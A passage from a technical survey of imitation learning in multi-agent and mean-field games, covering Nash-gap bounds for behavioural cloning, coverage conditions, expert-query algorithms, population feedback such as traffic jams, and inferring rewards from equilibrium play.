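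If C_max is finite, learning is possible, and the question becomes how many recordings it takes. For the lower bound, the October paper replaces the payoffs in state 3 with a version of Matching Pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they do not, except that two heads win 1 + Δ, where Δ is either ε or 2ε. In equilibrium each player shows heads with probability 1/(2 + Δ/2). For ε = 0.1, this is 0.488 in one game and 0.476 in the other. Using one game's strategy in the other makes a player exploitable by an amount of order ε. To tell the two games apart, a learner must see the experts act in state 3 on the order of 1/ε² times, which here means a few thousand. If only one recording in C_max passes through state 3, perhaps because a few games happen to start there, the learner needs on the order of

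C_max/ε²

recordings in total. No method that uses only fixed recordings can avoid this.

Cloning comes close to this limit. For two-player zero-sum games with S states and at most A actions per player, the May paper proves that a clone of N recorded games satisfies, with probability 1 − δ,

NashGap ≤ C · 8/(1 − γ)² · √( S·A·log²(2S/δ) / N ),

where C adds up the coefficients for the two players' best responses to the clone.

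The proof bounds how much player 1 can gain over the equilibrium by playing a best response to the clone of player 2. Against the real player 2, this response earns no more than the expert player 1 does, because the expert is already playing a best response. The gain is therefore at most the difference between what the response earns against the clone and against the real player 2. That difference depends on how much the clone and the expert disagree in the states the response visits. The recordings bound the disagreement only when each state is weighted by how often it appears in them. Weighting states by how often the response visits them instead multiplies the bound by at most C.

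Solving the bound for N shows that on the order of C_max²/ε² recordings are enough for cloning, so halving the target gap ε takes four times as many. The lower bound for methods that use fixed recordings also grows as 1/ε². No such method can improve on that rate, which is why Freihaut and colleagues call cloning rate-optimal. The bounds still differ by a factor of C_max and by powers of the horizon and of the numbers of states and actions, and the best possible dependence on these is unknown.

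An experiment with the original three-state payoffs shows the effect of coverage. State 3 appeared in all, half, a quarter or none of the recordings, so C_max was 1, 2, 4 or infinite. The expert always chooses top in state 3, so the clone can learn the right action from one visit. In the first three cases, the clone needed on average 1, 2 and 4 recordings to reduce the Nash gap from 5.5 to 0. With no visits, the gap stayed at 5.5. C_max is hard to calculate in more realistic games, even for a small grid, so a designer usually cannot check beforehand whether cloning is safe.

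### Recordings that cover every state

The most direct remedy is to record experts who visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if the learner exactly matches these experts' state–action occupancies, it recovers their policies and the Nash gap is zero.

Matching only how often the experts visit each state is not enough. Bergerault and colleagues give an example with two players who share a reward, three states and a random start. The experts always choose the same pair of actions, spend a third of their time in each state and earn 2/3 per step on average. If player 2 always switches to the other action, the players still spend a third of their time in each state but lose 1 per step. Player 2 could gain (5/3)/(1 − γ) by switching back. For γ = 0.9 that is 16.7, and no gap can exceed 20. The value gap is also 16.7, so this copy fails even if nobody deviates.

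With real data the match is never exact, and rare states become expensive. Suppose that the experts spend at least a share β of their time in every state. Tang and colleagues also assume a limit u on how much one wrong step can change a player's total reward, like the μ in DAgger's guarantee. For both joint cloning and joint adversarial imitation with error ε, they show that the regret gap is at most of order

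εuH/β,

and that neither method can do better in the worst case. The factor 1/β can grow exponentially with the horizon. If reaching some state takes ten choices in a row that the experts each make half the time, they get there in about one game in a thousand.

Adversarial imitation therefore loses the advantage over cloning that it has with a single agent. If the experts spend a fraction β of their time in some state, the learner can choose wrongly there a fraction ε/β of the time and change the occupancy measure by only about ε. A player who deviates so that the game always reaches that state faces the full error rate of ε/β.

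Tang and colleagues propose MALICE (Multi-agent Aggregation of Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) to remove the factor 1/β. It weights the cloning error in each recorded state by how much more often a deviation visits that state than the experts do, then minimises the weighted error for the deviation that makes it largest. Estimating the weights requires running the learner's policies with deviations, but no new answers from the expert. With MALICE, the regret gap is at most of order εuH.

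This guarantee is less of an improvement than it looks, because ε now stands for the weighted error. The weights can be as large as 1/β, so making that error small takes many visits to the rare states. The lower bound of C_max/ε² also applies to MALICE, since it learns about the experts' choices only from the recordings. MALICE also requires a lot of computation, because each round considers every possible deviation separately. In a game with 72 states and four actions, a player has more than 10⁴³ deterministic policies to deviate to.

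### Asking the expert

If an expert can answer questions, the learner can find out what to do in states that the recordings miss. BLADES (Bend Learner, Aggregate Datasets of Expert Suggestions), which Tang and colleagues also introduced, extends DAgger to games. In each round, every player tries every deviation from the current policies, and the algorithm asks the expert for recommendations in the states that result, then trains on all the answers so far. Its regret gap is at most of order εuH without any assumption about coverage. Like MALICE, it goes through an exponential number of deviations, and its analysis does not give the number of questions needed to reach a given error.

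In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues present algorithms that have a bound on the number of questions and need a practical amount of computation. The first, MAIL-BRO, relies on an oracle, a subroutine that returns a best response to any policy. In each round, the oracle finds the best way to exploit the current copy of each player. The learner plays this exploiter against the copy, picks a state from that game, asks the expert for an action there, and shifts the copy's probabilities towards the answer. The questions therefore concern states that an exploiter would lead the game to. To reach a Nash gap of ε, MAIL-BRO needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions and as many oracle calls. But computing a best response normally requires the reward, which the learner does not know.

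Their second algorithm, MURMAIL, does without the oracle. It replaces the exploiter with an explorer who looks for states where the copy and the expert disagree. The explorer's reward in each state is the squared distance between the expert's action probabilities πᴱ and the copy's probabilities π, which satisfies

‖πᴱ − π‖² = Pr(a = a′) − 2·E[π(a)] + ‖π‖²,

where a and a′ are two independent answers from the expert. The learner can therefore estimate the reward by asking the same question twice, without knowing the expert's probabilities. In state 3 of the three-state game, the expert always answers top and the clone gives each action probability 1/2, so the reward is 1 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/2. In states 1 and 2 it is zero, and the explorer goes to state 3.

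MURMAIL needs many expert queries because it finds a new explorer in every round. It runs for on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, and each round has on the order of 1/ε⁴ exploration steps that query the expert. The total is of order 1/ε⁸, so halving the target gap ε multiplies the number of queries by 256.

MAIL-WARM, from *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, instead explores once, at the start. For every state and time step, it uses reinforcement learning to find policies for player 1 that reach that state at that time, with the expert playing as player 2 and a reward only for reaching the state. It then plays randomly chosen policies from this set against the expert and records what the expert does. After repeating this with the roles reversed, it runs ordinary behavioural cloning on the new recordings.

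Concentrability has a known limit in the new recordings. With S states, A actions for the explorer and H steps, no deviation reaches a state and takes an action there more than 2SAH times as often as the recordings do. This limit excludes states that are hard for any policy to reach, but those states contribute little to the Nash gap. Cloning on these recordings needs on the order of 1/ε² questions. No algorithm can improve on this rate, even with questions, as a one-state game with the Matching Pennies payoffs shows.

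The table compares the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games, leaving out logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, or 1/(1 − γ) for discounted games, and A is the larger of the two players' action counts.

| Method | What it requires | Expert data for a Nash gap of order ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Fixed recordings with finite C_max | H⁴·S·A·C_max²/ε² |
| MAIL-BRO | Questions and a best-response oracle | H⁴·S·A²/ε⁴ |
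| MURMAIL | Questions | H¹²·S⁴·A⁵/ε⁸ |
| MAIL-WARM | Questions | H⁷·S³·A³/ε² |

These are worst-case growth rates, far too large to use as budgets. With 10 states, 3 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the entry is about 3 × 10¹³ for MAIL-WARM and 2 × 10²⁶ for MURMAIL. The entry for cloning here is smaller than MAIL-WARM's until C_max reaches about 950. Asking questions may therefore not be worth the trouble when the recordings cover the game reasonably well.

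Experiments in the May paper show this trade-off on a small scale. Freihaut and colleagues used a seven-state version of their zero-sum game, with three actions per player and γ = 0.9, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The game has two equilibria that follow different paths, and in a zero-sum game any mixture of equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium. When the experts took each path's action half the time, cloning reduced the Nash gap faster than MURMAIL. When they always took the same path, cloning failed no matter how much data it had, but MURMAIL still succeeded. Cloning was also faster in a randomly generated ten-state game that could start in any state.

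In the October paper, Freihaut and colleagues tested a race between two players on a 3 × 3 grid, which has 72 joint positions. The first to reach a corner wins 1 and the other loses 1, and both start three moves away. Over ten runs, the clone's Nash gap levelled off well above zero. Recordings that mixed several equilibria lowered this level, but not to zero. Under both MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM, the gap kept shrinking with more questions, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer. For practical use, the May paper suggests starting MURMAIL from a clone of any existing recordings, so that the explorer concentrates on the states missing from them.

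All these methods need an expert who can give equilibrium answers in situations that competent players never produce. For MAIL-WARM, the expert must also play whole games against opponents who are only exploring. Logs of past traffic or matches cannot replace such an expert.

The main theorems of both Freihaut papers cover only two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states, but the appendices extend the algorithms to n players with arbitrary rewards. The number of questions grows as n² for MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL and as n⁴ for MAIL-WARM. The May paper only sketches the argument for the n² rate. The number does not grow exponentially, because each player explores alone while the others follow fixed policies. The results of Tang and colleagues and of Bergerault and colleagues apply to any number of players with arbitrary rewards.

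### Experts with dominant strategies

Some games are safe to copy from recordings alone. A player's strategy is dominant if it is a best response to anything that the others might do. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is dominant. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if all n experts play dominant strategies and the clone of each player has error at most ε, then

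NashGap ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)².

The best way to exploit the copies is then to play as the expert would, which keeps the game close to the recorded states. The resulting bound on the Nash gap matches cloning's bound on the value gap up to a factor of 2. The cloning error must still be very small. With two players and γ = 0.9, it can be at most 0.00025 to guarantee a Nash gap of 0.1.

Most games lie between this case and the three-state game. To describe them, Bergerault and colleagues define δ(ε) as the most that a player's best response can change, measured in the states that the experts visit, when the other players' policies change by at most ε in those states. The Nash gap is then at most

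(2nε + δ(ε))/(1 − γ)².

δ is zero when the players have dominant strategies. In the three-state game, even a clone with no error in the recorded states is enough to change player 2's choice in state 1, so the bound does not shrink to zero as the cloning error does.

Full coverage does not prevent such jumps. In another of their examples, player 1 takes a long detour to delay reaching a final state where player 2 wins. For γ = 0.9, a detour of 73 states puts the final state so far off that a clone can be completely wrong there and still have an average error below 0.01. If the clone of player 2 makes a losing choice in the final state, player 1's best response is to go there at once instead of taking the detour.

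Bergerault and colleagues argue that entropy bonuses smooth out best responses and so keep δ small. Experts who receive these bonuses also choose every action some of the time, so enough recordings will cover every state that play can reach, although some states may appear very rarely.

Calculating the Nash gap from the measured imitation error is also hard. Bergerault and colleagues show that even finding the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error in the occupancy measure is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. This holds even for two players who each move once, and even if the whole game, including the rewards, is known.

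### Games too large for a table

The results on concentrability treat all states as unrelated, so a learner knows nothing about a state it has not seen. A chess player in an unfamiliar position, however, can often rely on its resemblance to familiar ones. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of generalisation in linear Markov games with any number of players. In these games, d known features describe each state and each action of a player. When the other players act as the experts do, the player's average reward and the probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of these features.

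A clone can then learn from recordings that miss some states, provided that they cover the relevant features. Viano and colleagues replace C_max with a coefficient C_φ, which compares the average features that a deviation encounters with the features in the recordings. C_φ is never larger than C_max and can be finite when C_max is infinite. Cloning reaches a Nash gap of ε with a number of recordings of order

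H⁵·C_φ²·d/ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors and a bound on the size of the weights. The result also assumes that the features are rich enough to express the experts' policies, at least as a limit of policies that randomise less and less.

Choosing features involves a trade-off. If every state and action has the same features, C_φ is 1, its minimum, but those features can describe only games where the next state always comes from the same distribution. If every state–action pair has its own feature, nothing learned in one state carries over to another, and the lower bound for ordinary Markov games applies again. In the three-state game, features would help the clone in state 3 only if that state resembled a recorded state where the expert also chose top, and if such resemblance reliably predicted the expert's action.

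Viano and colleagues also give an algorithm that queries the expert and avoids any concentrability coefficient. The number of queries depends on the number of features d, not on the number of states. MAIL-WARM, by contrast, solves a separate learning problem for each state and time step, which is impossible in a game such as Connect4. A neural-network version of the new algorithm clearly outperformed cloning on both Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

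## Copying a large population

In a game with a few players, one deviator can make even a perfect copy of the experts fail. This cannot happen in a mean-field game, because one player's deviation does not move the others off the recorded path. If the others copy the experts exactly on that path, the deviator faces the same population it would face among the experts, where no deviation increases its reward. A clone with zero error therefore has a Nash gap of zero, even if the recordings cover no other states.

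Small errors are more dangerous here because all players follow the same learned policy and so make the same errors, which together shift the population that everyone is responding to. Ramponi and colleagues showed that how much harm this shift can do depends on whether the population affects only the players' rewards or also their transitions.

### A policy that everyone adopts

Earlier methods for imitation in mean-field games trained a single learner to do well in a population that stays at the experts' equilibrium. This suits a newcomer who joins the experts, but not a navigation app whose advice every driver follows.

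Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver's delay equals the share of drivers on the same road. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each road, and everyone has a delay of 0.5. Now suppose an app learns to send all its users left. A single user among the experts still has a delay of 0.5, so the app is perfect by the newcomer's standard. But if everyone uses it, each driver has a delay of 1, and a driver who ignored it and went right would have a delay of 0.

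Ramponi and colleagues therefore grade a copy by its Nash gap when everyone adopts it, which they call the Nash imitation gap. This gap is 1 for the app that sends everyone left. If the app sends 60% of drivers left, the average cost is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and a driver who always goes right has a cost of 0.40. The Nash gap is 0.12, although the value gap is only 0.02.

### When only the reward depends on the population

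On a crowded beach, people may enjoy themselves less but can still walk wherever they like. Ramponi and colleagues' bounds for such games, where the population affects rewards but not movement, use two constants. The first, r_max, is the largest absolute value of the reward a player can receive in the experts' population. The second, L_r, limits the effect of the population on rewards, so that a change in the distribution from ρ to ρ′ changes any reward by at most L_r‖ρ − ρ′‖₁. For a crowding penalty of c·ρ(s), L_r = c is enough.

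Write ρᴱ for the experts' distribution ρ(πᴱ), and let D be the distance between the experts' and the learner's occupancy measures, added up over the H steps. A deviator's gain, V(π′, ρ(π)) − V(π, ρ(π)), is then the sum of four parts:

| Part of the gain | Formula | At most |
|---|---|---|
| What the deviation earns among the copies, beyond what it would earn among the experts | V(π′, ρ(π)) − V(π′, ρᴱ) | L_r·D |
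| What the deviation would gain among the experts | V(π′, ρᴱ) − V(πᴱ, ρᴱ) | 0 |
| What a single copy loses among the experts | V(πᴱ, ρᴱ) − V(π, ρᴱ) | r_max·D |
| What a copy loses when all the others are copies too | V(π, ρᴱ) − V(π, ρ(π)) | L_r·D |

In games with a few players, there was no limit on how much extra a deviation could earn against the copies. Here, the deviator visits the same states with the same probabilities whether the population consists of experts or copies. Only the rewards in those states differ, and the size of the shift in the population limits that difference.

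The four parts add up to at most (r_max + 2L_r)·D. If a learner matches the experts' occupancy measure to within ε at every step, D is at most Hε, which gives

NashGap ≤ H(r_max + 2L_r)ε.

For a clone with error ε, drift can raise D to order H²ε, as with a single expert, and the bound becomes

NashGap ≤ H²(r_max + 2L_r)ε.

Both bounds depend on the horizon exactly as they do for one expert acting alone. With r_max = L_r = 1, the effect of the population triples them.

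Neither method needs to learn how the reward depends on the population. Because the transitions don't depend on the population, the game without its reward is an ordinary single-agent environment, where any single-agent method works, including DAgger. The temporary reward in adversarial imitation can depend on just the state, the action and the time step. Some earlier algorithms also used the population distribution as an input to this reward, but the distribution is hard to represent when there are many states. Copying doesn't require this input because the experts' distribution at a given time step is always the same.

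### When the population also changes the transitions

A traffic jam affects where drivers can go as well as how much they enjoy the trip. The constant L_P measures the strength of this effect:

‖P(· | s, a, ρ) − P(· | s, a, ρ′)‖₁ ≤ L_P‖ρ − ρ′‖₁.

With L_P = 1, moving 1% of the population to another state can change a player's probability of ending up in a given state by up to one percentage point.

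Copying errors can now feed on themselves. Let Dₙ be the distance between the copies' and the experts' population distributions at step n. At the next step this difference carries over. It also changes everyone's transition probabilities, which adds up to L_P·Dₙ, and the copies make new errors, which add up to ε. Therefore

Dₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 + L_P)Dₙ + ε,

and since both populations start out the same,

Dₙ ≤ ε[(1 + L_P)ⁿ − 1]/L_P.

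The difference grows like a savings account that receives a deposit of ε at every step and pays interest at rate L_P. For cloning, Ramponi and colleagues obtain

NashGap ≤ [H²r_max + 2(1 + L_P)ᴴ(r_max + L_r)/L_P²]ε.

When the proof's negative terms are kept, the bound on the total shift approaches order H²ε as L_P goes to zero, where the population hardly matters. The stated bound diverges there because it divides by L_P² and drops some of those terms to simplify the formula.

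Adversarial imitation can compare occupancy measures in two different settings. One option is to run the learner among the experts, like a single test car in real traffic. Several earlier mean-field algorithms effectively do this, with an estimate of the experts' distribution taken from the data. If ε is the error in the test car's occupancy measure, then

NashGap ≤ [H·r_max + 2(1 + L_P)ᴴ(r_max + L_r)/L_P]ε.

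The growth is still exponential, because the test car never meets the traffic that would arise if every car drove as it does.

The other option is to let the learner's own population drive the game. In each trial run everyone follows the learned policy, and the learner compares the resulting occupancy measure with the experts'. The error ε then measures the shift in the population directly, so the shift is at most ε at every step and has no room to compound. It can still alter a deviator's transition probabilities by up to L_P·ε per step, and these changes add up over time. The result is a quadratic bound:

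NashGap ≤ [H(r_max + 2L_r) + 3H²L_P·r_max]ε.

The table shows the factor that multiplies ε in each bound when r_max = L_r = 1 and L_P = 0.1.

| Method | H = 20 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3,091 | 5.5 million |
| Matching occupancies among the experts | 289 | 551,000 |
| Matching occupancies in the learner's own population | 180 | 3,300 |

ε stands for a different error in each row, so the quadratic bound does not make a clone any safer. A clone with a tiny cloning error may have a huge occupancy error once the whole population adopts it. A learner that can run its own population has the advantage because it can see the shift and correct it.

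Such a learner has to solve a harder problem in each round. The population changes along with the policy, so the learner has to find the social optimum for the temporary reward f, which is a mean-field control problem. This does not assume that the experts are socially optimal, because f is only used to tell the two populations apart.

Ramponi and colleagues left the design of a practical algorithm to future work, and they point out one theoretical obstacle. In the theory of ordinary adversarial imitation, the result is the same whether the reward or the policy is chosen first. This relies on the average of two achievable occupancy measures also being achievable. When the population affects transitions, the average may not be achievable, because a population that mixes two policies produces different transition probabilities from a population that follows either one.

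### A trap that spreads

Ramponi and colleagues illustrate the feedback with a game they call the attractor, which resembles a traffic jam that never clears. Every driver starts out moving. A driver who gets stuck stays stuck and loses 1 point per step. A careless action always leads into the jam. A careful action leads there with probability L·x, capped at 1, where x is the share of drivers already stuck and L is this game's L_P.

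The experts are always careful, so nobody ever gets stuck. Now suppose that everyone follows a copy that is careless with probability α at each step. The share of stuck drivers then grows according to

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (1 − xₙ)[α + (1 − α)·min(1, L·xₙ)].

The table gives the results for α = 0.01. Its last row follows a single driver who is always careful, surrounded by copies.

| Probability of being stuck after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
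|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy, L = 0 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| A copy, L = 1 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 14% | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| A careful driver among copies, L = 1 | 0% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 23% | 44% | 70% |

For L = 1 there is an exact formula. A moving driver keeps moving only by choosing the careful action, with probability 1 − α, and then escaping the jam, with probability 1 − xₙ. The share of drivers still moving after n steps is therefore

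1 − xₙ = (1 − α)^(2ⁿ − 1),

compared with (1 − α)ⁿ when L = 0. Each extra step roughly doubles the exponent, so halving α delays the collapse by only about one step. With α = 0.01, more than half the drivers are stuck by step 7. A copy that is a hundred times more accurate reaches that point at step 13.

The general bound on Dₙ is nearly exact here. It limits the stuck share to 1%, 3%, 7%, 15%, 31% and 63% over the first six steps, and the actual share falls clearly below these limits only when few drivers are left to get stuck.

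In their numerical study, Ramponi and colleagues varied α for five values of L from 0.01 to 2 and five horizons H from 3 to 100 steps, and plotted the loss against each kind of error. Cloning error was the least reliable indicator of the loss. As L or H grew, it had to be smaller to guarantee the same loss. Occupancy error among the experts was about as informative as occupancy error in the learner's own population when L and H were small, but behaved more like cloning error when they were large. Occupancy error in the learner's own population was always the best indicator, and its relation to the loss depended much less on L and H.

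The case in the table shows why. Over eight time steps, including the start, the copy's cloning error is 0.02, and its largest occupancy error is 0.15 when it drives among the experts. When every driver uses the copy, the largest occupancy error is 1.45 out of a possible 2. Only this last measurement shows that most drivers end up in the jam.

For these plots, Ramponi and colleagues calculate the Nash gap as the total time that a copy spends stuck, which is 1.71 steps in this case, but this is the value gap. The two would be equal only if a deviator could avoid the jam, and when L is positive, careful drivers also get stuck. An always-careful deviator among the copies spends 1.52 steps stuck, so by their own definition the Nash gap is 0.18. It never exceeds 0.19, however long the game lasts. No driver can therefore gain much by behaving differently, even though the copies do far worse than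 the experts.

The two gaps become equal if the game includes a side street that a moving driver can turn into at any time, where the reward is 0 and nobody gets stuck. Staying on the main road is still an equilibrium for the experts, who earn 0 either way. In a population of copies, a driver who deviates can turn off at once and lose nothing, so the Nash gap equals the copies' full loss.

This version also helps to settle whether the exponential bounds are too pessimistic. Ramponi and colleagues prove only upper bounds and note that no matching lower bound is known. In the game with the side street and L = 1, a clone with a very small error ε = 2α has a Nash gap of about

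(2ᴴ − H − 1)ε/2.

Any bound on the Nash gap that is proportional to the cloning error must therefore grow exponentially with the horizon. The same argument gives growth of order (1 + L)ᴴ for other values of L, which matches the base in the upper bound. A bound proportional to the occupancy error among the experts must also grow exponentially, because in this game that error is at most H times the cloning error. In a game of 20 steps, keeping the Nash gap below 1 requires a cloning error of at most about two in a million.

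This calculation describes how errors grow but does not determine how many demonstrations a learner needs. The experts in this game always choose the same action on the main road, so one recording is enough to clone them perfectly. Exponential growth matters when some error remains after training, for example because the experts randomise or the learner's model cannot represent their policy exactly.

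### Shocks that hit everyone

So far the experts' population has followed the same path every time, which means the time step alone determines its distribution and a policy can ignore the population. Real populations also face common shocks, such as a political announcement that moves a whole market or a change in the weather that affects every wind farm in a region. These shocks can make the population distribution at the same time step very different from one run to the next.

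*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) extends the analysis to common noise, a random shock that affects all players' transition probabilities at once. A policy πₙ(a | s, ρ) chooses an action a based on the player's own state s and the current population distribution ρ. A policy that cannot observe ρ has to average over situations that the experts would treat differently. For example, if the experts leave a bar when it is crowded and stay when it is quiet, and it is crowded half the time, a policy that cannot observe the crowd will leave half the time whether the bar is crowded or quiet.

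Earlier methods for computing equilibria with common shocks mostly made the policy depend on the history of shocks instead. This soon becomes unmanageable, because even if each shock has only two possible values, there are about 10¹⁵ possible histories after 50 steps.

Lambrecht and Laurière ask how well a copy does when it joins a population of experts, and how close it is to an equilibrium when everyone adopts it. Let ε be the cloning error, averaged over the shocks and the populations that the experts produce. For a single copy that joins the experts, the loss relative to an expert is at most

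H²r_max·ε.

This result holds however sharply rewards, transitions or policies react to the population. One newcomer does not change the population, so the copy and an expert face the same sequence of distributions under the same shocks. But the guarantee is limited, since even the app that sends everyone left passes this test perfectly.

If everyone adopts the copy, the experts' reactions matter too. Suppose that a change in the distribution from ρ to ρ′ changes any player's action probabilities by at most L_E‖ρ − ρ′‖₁ on average. The Nash gap then satisfies

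NashGap ≤ [H²r_max + 2(1 + L_P + L_E)ᴴ(L_r + r_max(1 + L_E))/(L_P + L_E)²]ε.

The bound grows exponentially even when the population has no effect on the transitions (L_P = 0). The copies' errors shift the population, the other players react to the shift, and their reactions shift it further. With L_E = 0.5, the exponential factor is about 58 after 10 steps and 3,300 after 20.

This bound may be too pessimistic in many games, because L_E measures how strongly players react but not in which direction. Drivers who avoid a crowded road tend to reduce an accidental imbalance between roads, and people who follow a crowd enlarge it, but the bound does not distinguish between them. Lambrecht and Laurière, like Ramponi and colleagues, prove no lower bounds. Their Nash gap also includes only deviations that react to the population no more sharply than L_E allows.

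Matching occupancies in the learner's own population again replaces the exponential by a quadratic:

NashGap ≤ [H(r_max + 2L_r + 3L_E·r_max) + 3H²(L_P + L_E)r_max]ε,

where ε is now the average occupancy error over the shocks. For a newcomer among experts, however, this error is the less convenient one to control. The corresponding bound on its loss requires transitions and policies to react smoothly to the population, because the learner measured its error in a different population from the one it joins.

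### Three games with common shocks

Lambrecht and Laurière tested how much observing the population helps. In each of three games, they computed an approximate equilibrium to serve as the expert, then trained one copy that could observe the population distribution and one that could not. They tried 25 combinations of settings per game and repeated the whole procedure five times for each.

The first game has two states, and players prefer the less crowded one. Normally a player's action determines its next state, but with probability η a force that acts on the whole population overrides the choice. This force sends a player to state 1 with probability

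e·ρ(1)/[e·ρ(1) + (1 − e)·ρ(0)],

where the shock e is a random number between 0 and 1 that is the same for everyone. If the population is evenly split, a shock of 0.9 gives state 1 a probability of 90%. If only 20% of players are in state 1, the same shock gives it 69%. A shock of 0.5 reproduces the current shares. The experiments varied η from 0 to 1 and also changed how often extreme shocks occurred.

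The training data were 2,000 recorded games with 100 players each. The population-aware copy estimated what an expert would do at a given population distribution by averaging the experts' actions from moments when the distribution was similar, giving the closest matches the most weight. The other copy averaged the experts' actions at the same time step across all recorded games.

In the second game, holidaymakers move for 50 steps among 20 positions on a circular beach. They want to be near a bar but dislike crowds and walking, and they lose interest in the bar when more than 10% of the population is there. A shock at a given position can move everyone there by up to five places. The experiments varied the probability of a shock from 10% to 50%, and also varied how strongly the holidaymakers disliked crowds.

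The third game also has 20 positions but lasts 30 steps. The players want to be near one of two nightclubs and close to the population's average position. When more than 10% of the population is at a club, the music stops and the players there head for the other one, without knowing how full it is. At each step, a shock can move everyone in two neighbouring positions by up to six places.

The two larger games required a new way to compute the experts. Lambrecht and Laurière adapted fictitious play, in which each round trains a neural network to respond as well as possible to the average of the populations from earlier rounds. After 40 rounds, they trained one more network to reproduce the average population path of all the resulting policies, and used it as the expert. The copies learned from simulations with 1,000 experts to predict the experts' actions from the state. The population-aware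 copy also used the current distribution.

In all three games, the copy that observed the population consistently did better than the one that did not. It reproduced how the experts changed their actions as the crowd moved, while the other reproduced only their average behaviour. The advantage in reward among the experts was less clear in the nightclub game. The copies' performance also varied considerably with the settings.

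These results support observing the population, but they do not test the remedy for exponential error growth. Lambrecht and Laurière trained both copies by cloning and used the occupancy error in the learner's own population only to evaluate them. The tests also favoured the learner, which could watch a large simulated population directly under many different shocks. Someone with records of a real market or city might see only part of the population and a few large shocks.

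## Inferring rewards from the play of a few players

A learner that knew what each player wanted could work out how to play in states that were never recorded. But equilibrium play gives limited evidence of what the players want, even in a game with a single move.

### One equilibrium, many games

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare, and catching a stag takes both of them. Freihaut and Ramponi use a version in which each earns 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

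Suppose an observer always sees both hunters choose stag. If this is an equilibrium, the observer learns one inequality per player:

r₁(stag, stag) ≥ r₁(hare, stag) and r₂(stag, stag) ≥ r₂(stag, hare).

Each player's other two payoffs can be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two tables, here called X and Y, that fit the observation. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| Player 1, player 2 | Real game | Game X | Game Y |
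|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In game X, hunting stag is dominant, so both players hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Game Y has two new equilibria, in each of which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare. A planner who solves game Y might choose one of these. In the real game, the player hunting hare could then gain 3 by switching to stag, so the Nash gap is 3.

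The Nash gap grows in longer games. Freihaut and Ramponi describe a game in which the players' first actions send them to one of three states, where they stay forever. If they receive the stag hunt's payoffs at every step after that and γ = 0.9, the same mistake gives a Nash gap of 27. In general, a learner can know the observed equilibrium exactly, choose a non-constant reward that fits it, solve the resulting game without error, and still have a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ).

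Rewards are also ambiguous for a single agent, but the learner can guard against this by choosing a reward under which the expert's policy is strictly better than every other. All optimal policies of a single agent have the same value, so a planner can then return only the expert's policy. In a game, strict preferences don't guarantee this. Suppose the real game is X, but the learner infers the stag hunt's payoffs. Under these payoffs, each player strictly prefers the observed action, since a hunter whose partner hunts stag earns 3 from stag and 0 from hare. But the planner may choose the equilibrium in which both hunt hare, and in game X either player could then gain 1 by switching.

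Freihaut and Ramponi also consider accepting only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the real game. The observer would then have to know all the equilibria, even though the players may only ever play one. Computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

### The feasible reward set

In a Markov game, the feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the experts' policies are a Nash equilibrium from every state. Checking one player's reward is a one-agent problem, because the definition holds the other players' policies fixed. If the experts do not randomise and the others choose a*₋ᵢ in state s, player i's reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

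rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) Vᵢ(s′) − Lᵢ(s, aᵢ),

where the sum runs over next states s′. Lᵢ is what the player loses by choosing aᵢ once and then returning to the equilibrium. It is zero for the expert's own action and at least zero for any other. Vᵢ can be any function of the state, which is the freedom of potential shaping again.

The formula restricts a player's rewards only for joint actions in which all the other players do what the experts do. With five players and four actions each, every player has 1,024 payoffs in each state, and the formula restricts only four of them.

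In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues use the same reduction to split an N-player problem into N single-agent problems. This makes the computation manageable, but they observe that rewards learned naively this way lack useful structure.

### How much data the set requires

A learner usually has to estimate both the experts' policies and the transition probabilities. For experts in a Nash equilibrium who do not randomise, Freihaut and Ramponi analyse a learner that can try any joint action in any state and see what follows. To estimate the feasible set to accuracy ε, it needs on the order of

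γ²·r_max²·S·(A₁·A₂ ⋯ Aₙ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples, where S is the number of states, Aᵢ is player i's number of actions and r_max is the largest absolute reward. The product of the action counts appears because the method tries every joint action separately. Ten players with five actions each have nearly 10 million joint actions. This is an upper bound for one sampling method, so a better method might need less. More data also does not help the learner choose among the rewards in the set.

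In a game with a single move there are no transitions to estimate. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) studied this case for two players with k actions each in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, and found that estimating the set of feasible payoffs can still be impossible. Suppose player 2 always hunts stag, and player 1 has hunted stag in every recording. If player 1 never hunts hare, stag must be at least as good as hare against this partner. But if player 1 hunts hare once in a million games, the two must be equally good, because a player in equilibrium randomises only between equally good actions. The feasible sets in these two cases are far apart, but the recordings will almost certainly look the same.

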